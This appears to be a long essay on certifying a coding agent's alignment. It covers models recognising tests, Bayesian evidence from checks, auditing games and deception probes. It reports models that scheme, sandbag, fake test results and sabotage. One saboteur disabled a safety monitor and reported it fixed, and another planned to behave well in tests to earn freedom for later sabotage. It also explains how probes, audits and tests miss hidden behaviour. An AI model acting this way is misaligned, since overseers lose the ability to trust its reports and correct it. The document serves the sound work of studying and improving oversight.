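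The researchers could find the discrepancy without reading the software. They needed an instrument that could measure the same pollutant outside the laboratory, and a drive that the car could not distinguish from ordinary driving. To get a confession, the regulators also needed the power to keep new models off the market.

The coding agent would be harder to catch than Volkswagen's cars. A car's exhaust contains nitrogen oxides on every trip, and instruments can measure them, so a few drives were enough. An agent might betray its operators once in 100,000 tasks, or only when it first comes across a server without logs, and no instrument detects back doors. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software on purpose, so some people knew about it and could be questioned. If an agent picked up a similar habit in training, its developer might know no more about it than the certifier does.

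### Whether models recognise tests

Evidence about evaluation awareness is easy to misread because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

The simplest way to measure whether models recognize tests is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about whether each was a test. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest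 model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked, these scores do not show whether they consider the question unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly, and Li and colleagues say nobody has checked whether they did.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention testing. Counting the answers that mention testing can therefore badly underestimate how often models recognise tests.

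*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Anthropic suggesting that AI systems sometimes recognise tests of the kind our certifier would use. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and on 16% of a test for destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

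Models can start reasoning about the test situation without special training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that this reasoning increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

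Heidari and colleagues cite an outside organisation that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes what they do

The best-known evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its users did not intend. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety principles before it acts. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the rate of covert actions in tests unlike the training fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

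But the trained models also recognised tests more often. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the models' reasoning. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), reports that covert behaviour increased when they removed the thought of being tested and decreased when they inserted it. This is much better evidence than a correlation, since models might mention tests mostly in situations where they would have behaved well anyway. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested, as The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* points out.

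A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in honeypots, which are tests that offer a tempting opportunity to do so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a quick experiment that added one line to a honeypot's prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, but if the result holds up, a certifier can't assume that a new version will be as insensitive to tests as the last one.

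Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings, then compared this with how the models behaved in similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They remarked on being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

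The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. This may be because a model that takes a genuine warning for a planted one has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the tests to real cases only approximately.

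*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. This contradicts the Apollo result less than it seems to. If a model often recognises a test without saying so, its silence is poor evidence that it suspects nothing.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports that, across 37 open models, recognising tests, behaving differently in them, and being easy to steer varied largely independently. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of recognising a test differed in size and direction between models.

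A model's score for recognising tests cannot prove whether its test record is accurate. The certifier needs the difference between the rate of misbehaviour in tests and the rate in use, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call the evaluation differential. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If believing it is being tested lowers the model's rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

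The average result across realistic and artificial tests does not show whether a model behaves differently in the two. If half the tests are of each kind, a model that always misbehaves in one kind and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

Developers publish more about whether models recognize tests than about how recognition changes their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, readings of the model's internals connected test recognition to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or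 by how much. Without that information, a certifier who knows the test record needs correcting cannot work out the correction.

### Making tests more realistic

The obvious response is to build tests that the agent cannot tell from real work. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action, such as planting a back door, can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information that everything the agent sees carries about whether it is in a test, on a scale where complete certainty is about 0.69. If I is zero, the agent must behave the same way in both, and the 3/n rule is valid again.

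I has to be extremely small. If it is 0.01, the probability of a back door can still differ by up to 14 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce I to five billionths. These are worst-case figures, and few agents would exploit all the information available to them. But a certifier who doesn't know which cues an agent exploits has to rely on the worst case.

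Developers have tried to make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that even these tests can fail, because the agent's simulated tool responses contain inconsistencies that a model can notice. Li and colleagues examined a related method, in which the tester removes the end of a real conversation and has the model under test rewrite it. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, traces of the model that wrote the original still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

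A test that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, according to OpenAI. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, an article on Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, Kumari writes that the company is working to make its tests more realistic but admits that its methods for measuring test recognition are imperfect, so models may be recognising tests more often than researchers can detect.

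Some situations are hard to fake. To find out what the coding agent would do with the passwords to a bank's live systems, the developer must either give it the real passwords or build a convincing imitation of those systems.

### Suppressing recognition inside the model

If researchers cannot make a test convincing, they can try to alter the model so that it does not recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who first trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. The experiment is persuasive because they had trained the difference into the model themselves and knew what they should find.

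With an ordinary agent, nobody knows in advance what the method should reveal. If misbehaviour appears after the adjustment, the certifier has a strong reason to refuse the certificate, though the adjustment may also have damaged the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed one model's activations too hard, it returned empty answers. If the agent still behaves well, the researchers may have suppressed one cue and left another in place. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may refuse to give an outside certifier.

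Even a perfect version of this method would not expose every misaligned agent. An agent may be waiting for an opportunity, such as a machine without logs, and convincing it that a test is real does not create that opportunity.

### Watching real use

Reviewers can also observe the agent in actual use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars on the road. They would examine a random sample of the agent's real tasks without giving it any sign of which ones they had picked. Because the sample is drawn from the agent's actual work, the 3/n rule applies directly. If the agent does 10,000 tasks a day, a developer that reviewed all of them for 300 days and found no betrayals could support a claim that betrayals occur at most once in a million tasks.

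But by then the agent has been working on customers' servers for 300 days without the evidence the certificate was supposed to rest on. A developer can limit the danger by starting with a few customers and unimportant machines, but then the record covers only those. Customers must also agree to let strangers read their code.

Evaluation awareness can also affect records from real use. In the Codex logs, OpenAI's models sometimes remarked on being tested even though they were doing real work. An agent that suspects a test, or expects someone to read its logs, might behave well for that reason alone. This would do no harm as long as the agent kept thinking it might be watched, but the record would not show how it behaves once it stops thinking so.

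The record also covers only the opportunities the agent has had to misbehave. If a customer first gives the agent passwords to the customer's live systems in the tenth month, the nine clean months before that include no cases where the agent had that access.

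## How much indirect evidence should count, and when it is enough

Passing a check is evidence of alignment if aligned agents pass it more often than misaligned agents do, even if some misaligned agents pass. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the agent is misaligned divided by its probability if the agent is aligned. A ratio below 1 means the observation is evidence of alignment, a ratio above 1 means it is evidence of misalignment, and a ratio of 1 means it is evidence of neither.

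Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 10% probability that the coding agent is misaligned, and that 95% of aligned agents and 20% of misaligned agents pass a certain check. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of misalignment after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9, or about 0.111, and a pass lowers them to about 0.023, which is a probability of about 2.3%.

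For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 agents are misaligned, one check leaves 200 misaligned and 8,550 aligned agents, so 2.3% of the remaining agents are misaligned. Further checks remove agents from both groups. The figures below assume that the checks are independent, meaning that misaligned agents that pass one check are no more likely than other misaligned agents to pass the next, and the same holds for aligned agents.

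| Checks passed | Misaligned agents left | Aligned agents left | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 8,550 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 40 | 8,123 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 8 | 7,716 | 0.104% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 7,331 | 0.022% |

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. This raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 64%, so more than a third of the agents that fail are still aligned.

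The certifier needs to know how often misaligned agents pass, and developers can't learn that from the pass rate of ordinary models. If half of aligned agents but only 1% of misaligned agents passed a harsher check, one pass would reduce the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.22%, below the figure after two passes of the original check. If misaligned agents pass as often as aligned ones, perhaps because they recognise every test, the probability stays at 10% after any number of passes.

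### Where the 10% comes from

The agent either is or is not disposed to betray its operators, so the 10% describes the certifier's knowledge. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calls this epistemic uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about when a system will meet an input that makes it fail.

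Assessors of ordinary safety-critical systems can often start from a track record. For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Nobody can answer that question for alignment, because although researchers have caught some past models misbehaving, a clean history does not show that a model was aligned. A certifier could ask experts for their opinion, but they lack that record too.

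Disagreement about the starting point would matter less if there were many independent checks. A certifier who starts at 1% needs two passed checks to bring the probability below 0.1%, one who starts at 50% needs five, and one who starts at 90% needs six. With only one check, the certifier who started at 1% ends at 0.2% and the one who started at 50% ends at 17%, so they would probably disagree about whether to grant the certificate.

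### Checks that miss the same agents

If a second check gives every agent the same verdict as the first, it removes nobody, and the probability of misalignment stays at 2.3%. Partial overlap is more likely and nearly as damaging. For example, 100 of the 1,000 misaligned agents might be able to pass any check, while the other 900 each have a one in nine chance of passing any given one. One pass still leaves a probability of 2.3%, but two passes leave 1.3% instead of the 0.49% that independent checks would give. A third pass hardly helps, and each one after that slightly raises the probability, because those 100 agents always pass while 5% of the remaining aligned agents fail.

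Four passes bring the probability of misalignment below 0.1% only if no more than about 0.7% of misaligned agents can pass all four checks. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need to build about 400 misaligned agents and catch every one to support that figure. Even then, agents made misaligned on purpose may be easier to catch than agents that become misaligned without anyone noticing.

Software engineers have a similar problem when they test a single program repeatedly. Failures can cluster, because a series of similar inputs may all fall in the region where the program fails. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In the most extreme case of its model, every test has the same result as the first, so a thousand clean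 tests provide no more evidence than one. In the paper's remedy, the assessor states how likely it is that the tests are dependent, then works out the worst result consistent with that doubt, without needing to know how dependent they are.

A certifier can apply the idea to alignment checks. If there is a 5% chance that four seemingly separate checks are the same check in different forms, the probability of misalignment after four passes is 0.16%, instead of the 0.02% it would be if the checks were known to be separate. As long as that 5% chance remains, adding more checks never brings the probability below 0.1%. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence, such as the agent's actions and its internal activations, but someone still has to measure how much they overlap.

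### Checks that models are chosen or trained to pass

Developers also run checks, and how they use the results affects how strongly a pass counts as evidence for the certifier. A developer might make ten slightly different versions of an agent from one training run, all with the same disposition, and submit one that passed. If the agent is aligned, at least one version is almost certain to pass. If it is misaligned, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the ten results are independent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.89, and the probability of misalignment falls only from 10% to 9%. A certifier who did not know about the other nine versions would calculate that it had fallen to 2.3%.

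Choosing a version because it passed does not in itself weaken the evidence that the pass provides. If the ten versions had come from separate training runs, each with its own 10% chance of producing a misaligned agent, a version that passed would have a 2.3% chance of being misaligned, however many others had failed. But the certifier must count that pass only once. Repeating the check on the chosen version would add little evidence if the check tends to give the same agent the same verdict.

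Training against a check is worse, because it can teach an agent to pass without changing its disposition. Of the 1,000 misaligned agents, 800 initially fail. If the developer retrains every agent that fails until it passes, and this cures half of those 800 and teaches the other half to hide their misalignment, then 600 of the 10,000 agents are still misaligned. The probability of misalignment has fallen from 10% to 6%, but all 10,000 agents now pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the developer had instead discarded the agents that failed, 2.3% of the remaining agents would be misaligned. In practice nobody knows what share the training cured, so the probability after retraining could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

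Once a developer has repaired an agent in response to a failed check, the certifier should give less weight to a pass on that check. The certifier therefore needs some checks the developer has never used, and a record of every version the developer tried.

### When only part of the prior can be defended

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to assess the software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection, and the regulators accepted this weaker requirement. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident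 in one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as true, and they wanted to know whether such reasoning is ever valid.

Their method became known as conservative Bayesian inference. A full Bayesian calculation requires a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and experts find it hard to justify even one or two points on it. The conservative method requires only a belief that the expert can defend. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst answer.

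For example, a certifier might be 99% sure that the coding agent betrays its operators on at most one task in 2,000. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly one in 2,000 and a 1% chance that the agent betrays them on every task. The probability of a betrayal on the next task is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495. In general, if the claimed rate is y and the doubt about it is x, the bound is x + y − xy, which is never smaller than x. For the Sizewell reasoning to be valid before any testing, the experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in the figure of one in 10,000.

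The bound improves quickly with testing. A single clean task rules out an agent that always betrays. After 50 clean tasks, the worst remaining possibility is an agent that betrays about once in 50 tasks, which had a 36% chance of completing all 50 without betraying. The bound is then 0.000573, close to the original claim of 0.0005. It falls to 0.000504 after 1,000 clean tasks but can never go below 0.0005, because the certifier has not justified any belief about lower rates. Like the 3/n rule, the method cannot correct for tests that the agent recognised.

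A strong prior belief can replace a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues considered the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about one every 92 million miles. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence in this claim. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

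By the same formula, a certifier who is 90% confident that the coding agent's rate of betrayal is below one in ten million needs about 830,000 clean runs to support a claim of "at most once in a million tasks". The 3/n rule requires three million. A certifier who is only 10% confident needs 5.7 million. Starting with 90% confidence saves more than two million runs compared with the 3/n rule, but the certifier has to justify that confidence with evidence other than those runs.

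Zhao and colleagues also considered updates. Suppose an earlier version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the earlier version needed. It needs more because the assessor was 90% confident that the earlier version had met its engineering goal, but has no such direct belief about the new one. For a developer that updates its coding agent every few weeks, the belief that each version is probably no worse than the last may therefore be a poor basis for a certificate.

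A comparison in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an undefended prior can contribute. If an assessor treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. An assessor who keeps only what that prior implies about two rates, one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior between those two rates, and the assessor may have chosen that shape for convenience.

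After a failure, a developer would like to fix the fault and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing. If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, one failure then raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

The worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. If a certifier reuses it for the second claim, any error will be on the side of optimism, because the second claim's own worst case is at least as bad.

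Bishop and colleagues also allow for the belief that the system may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. Experts may find a claim of perfection easier to defend than a claim of a tiny failure rate if the program is simple and engineers have verified much of it. The coding agent is neither simple nor verified, but the certificate's claim resembles a claim of perfection in one respect. An agent without a hidden objective has no reason to betray its operators even once, however many honest mistakes it makes.

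Clean tests raise the probability of perfection slowly, though. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert starts 90% sure that a system is perfect and 99% sure that it fails less than once in 2,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the expert can be only about 94% sure that it is perfect, since a system that fails once in 2,000 demands would often get through 1,000 without failing.

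### From a probability to a decision

A certifier also has to weigh the harm of certifying a misaligned agent against the harm of refusing an aligned one. Suppose the first is 1,000 times the second. If p is the probability of misalignment, the expected harm is 1,000p from certifying the agent and 1 − p from refusing it. The certifier should certify the agent only if p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the worked example, three independent passes leave p at 0.104%, which is slightly too high, while four leave it at 0.022%, which is low enough.

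A near miss matters little in itself. At 0.104%, the expected loss is 1.04 for a pass and 1.00 for a refusal, so the wrong decision would make almost no difference on average. Requiring a fourth check has a more noticeable downside, because only 7,331 of the 9,000 aligned agents pass all four and the certifier turns away the other 19%. Their developers will probably make small changes and apply again, and the certifier will then face the problem of the ten versions.

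The rule needs a single value for p, which a certifier without an agreed prior does not have. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule, under which the assessor accepts a system only if the worst probability consistent with the beliefs the assessor has defended is acceptable. A certifier who can say only that the prior lies between 1% and 50% would have to use 50%, the most pessimistic value it cannot exclude, and require five passes.

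The ratio of 1,000 is also a judgement, and the customer whose servers are at stake may choose a higher one than the developer. The company can lower the ratio by reducing the actual harm a wrongful pass could do. If confining the agent to test servers makes a wrongful pass only 100 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the threshold rises to about 1% and two passes are enough. The Sizewell regulators could likewise demand less of the software because there was also a hardware system.

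### Evidence in proportion to the harm

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that a safety claim should require more evidence when the failures it rules out are more severe and harder to reverse. The proposal follows aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not set a figure for alignment, because researchers have neither data on how often such failures happen nor a clear list of how they could happen, and AI systems do not stay the same long enough to measure.

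The proposal sorts research claims into four tiers. Researchers doing exploratory work must label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and list what they are unsure about. Claims used to steer further research need an analysis plan and full reporting, including negative results. If researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, they must report deliberate attempts to make it fail, and an independent team must replicate the work or try to refute it. Claims used to justify deployment must meet all eight of Navaie's principles. The claim in the coding agent's certificate would belong in this top tier.

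Current research may be far from meeting these demands. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample was very small and coded by one person, but the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check reaches only 28%.

Without a figure, two certifiers could demand very different amounts of evidence for the same agent and both claim to be following the principle. The cost rule is more definite, since making a wrongful pass ten times as bad lowers the threshold to about a tenth. But it does not automatically account for irreversibility. If the agent wipes a database, the company can restore it from a backup and the certifier learns something about the agent, but if it publishes patients' medical records, nobody can make them secret again. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly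 say that resilience, the ability to recover from failures and adapt, suits new technologies where some learning by doing is acceptable, but does not directly apply where the harm is irreversible or otherwise too grave to risk.

One objection is that requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater can make certification impossible. If a wrongful pass is a million times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for an acceptable probability of misalignment is one in a million. An agent in the worked example must then pass eight independent checks, and a third of aligned agents fail at least one. If one misaligned agent in ten can beat every check, the probability of misalignment never falls below about 1.3%, and the certifier must refuse every agent once a wrongful pass is more than about 76 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. As the possible harm grows without limit, the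 threshold approaches zero, and any remaining doubt is enough for a refusal.

Navaie largely accepts the premise of this objection, that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Navaie therefore proposes making claims that outsiders can check and challenge, rather than certifying systems as safe.

The objection seems right for an agent that could cause a global catastrophe, but it may be a reason to refuse the certificate rather than to relax the standard. The objection is much weaker for an agent confined to one company's test servers, where the possible damage is limited and the company can repair most of it.

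Refusing to certify an agent can also be dangerous if customers install something worse instead. Suppose they would choose an unchecked rival with a 10% chance of being misaligned. An agent with a 1.3% chance would be safer if both could do the same damage, and the certifier could tell customers so. But being safer than a rival doesn't qualify an agent for the certificate, and 1.3% is still about thirteen times the threshold.

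## Kinds of indirect evidence and how they have performed

To measure how often misaligned agents pass a check, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and test whether a method finds it. They have done this repeatedly for audits and for probes of a model's internal activations, less often for models' written reasoning, and very rarely for records of how a model was trained and used.

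### Audits for hidden objectives

To find a goal or habit that a model does not admit to, an auditor questions the model, gives it tasks, and examines whatever else the developer provides. In a blind auditing game, one group plants a hidden objective in a model, and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Anthropic explains that the researchers trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams that studied the model found this objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that the teams with interpretability tools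 did much better than the team without access to the data. One of these tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into components that people can try to label. The comparison does not show whether the tools or the data made the difference, and four teams studying one model is a small sample.

The auditors lost a later game at Britain's AI Security Institute. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The auditors classified one of the five correctly by questioning the models and using deception probes, and two when they could also retrain the models, whereas calling every model harmless would have got three right.

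In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game closer to the coding agent's certificate. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. The auditor classified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries, but the auditor also had transcripts of open sabotage, which are better evidence than the score. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's detection of misalignment and reported the service fixed.

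Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores obscured those findings because thousands of other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour. A certifier who read only the report would have missed the other two saboteurs. None of the three had been trained to hide from auditors, so this was an easy case.

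Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again, so researchers have also tested language models as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent hold hundreds of parallel conversations with test models. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. In one of these behaviours, the model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a milder or a harsher method. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if at least one of its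 ten guesses was correct.

| Investigator's extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from set opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
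| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers had trained the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, so an audit that found nothing in one of these models would hardly lower the odds of a hidden behaviour. Tools that read or change activations helped a little with the easiest models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than plain conversation on all the models with the harsher training.

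Some tools found relevant evidence that the investigator then failed to use. In the models that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder identified a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for faked solutions. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, which a certifier needs to know along with the detection rate.

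### Probes on activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. To make a deception probe, researchers collect a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to deceive, then choose weights that give the deceptive examples higher scores.

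Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that such probes had AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999 on scenarios in which a model concealed something. AUROC, which Li and colleagues also used for test recognition, is here the probability that the probe rates a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to get the order wrong. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If the coding agent's 10,000 daily tasks included one betrayal, a probe that good would probably flag it, along with about 100 honest tasks, and reviewers could check them all in a day.

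Later work casts doubt on what these probes detect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All scored at least 0.998 on examples like the ones they had learned from. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite an instruction to lie, and the probes rated these examples as deceptive just as reliably as real lies. Kumar accepts that the probes may be detecting an intention to deceive, or merely the instruction to do so. If they detect only the instruction, they might miss an agent that plants a back door without being told to deceive.

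*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. The study tested five probes on two unfamiliar datasets. Four of them scored above 0.95 on a dataset whose honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions. The best probe scored 0.706 on a role-play dataset, where the deception is in the answers themselves. Apollo's probe had scored 0.964 on role-play with a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the gap.

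Kumar, however, found that probes could perform worse on larger models. On the largest Gemma model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. Some of that model's probes also fell to chance-level performance when the writing style changed.

Broader training examples can repair much of this. Probes trained on four extra writing styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on four other styles absent from their training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar recovery for probes meant to identify true statements. If a model always answers truthfully in the training examples, a probe may learn to detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the true answer. Probes trained only on cooperative examples scored near zero on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely, while probes trained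 on both cooperative and deceptive examples scored 1.000. The information was in the model's activations, but the researchers needed examples of the deception to find it. The coding agent's developer has no examples of the agent's betrayals, and a certifier who had such examples could refuse the certificate without using a probe.

Even good examples of deception are hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. It contrasts a bluffing poker player with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to check is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone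 called Alice is probably producing a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play is a further problem, because a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt may also change what a model takes to be true, so an answer that looks like a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector. For the coding agent, a probe that detects a habit of weakening one kind of security test might miss an agent that weakens tests only when it expects nobody to check.

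Internal evidence can show things that a model's outputs do not. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on reasoning models in which an internal sign that the model was about to refuse a request dropped sharply during its reasoning. Someone reading only the final answer could not have known that the model had come close to refusing.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a supposed employee claimed emergency authority and ordered a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur looked up the authority, found that it did not exist, and refused. Its actions showed nothing wrong, but it wrote in its chain of thought that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage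 later.

Reasoning can also expose flaws that nobody planted. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" before continuing (METR's investigation, quoted by Großmann).

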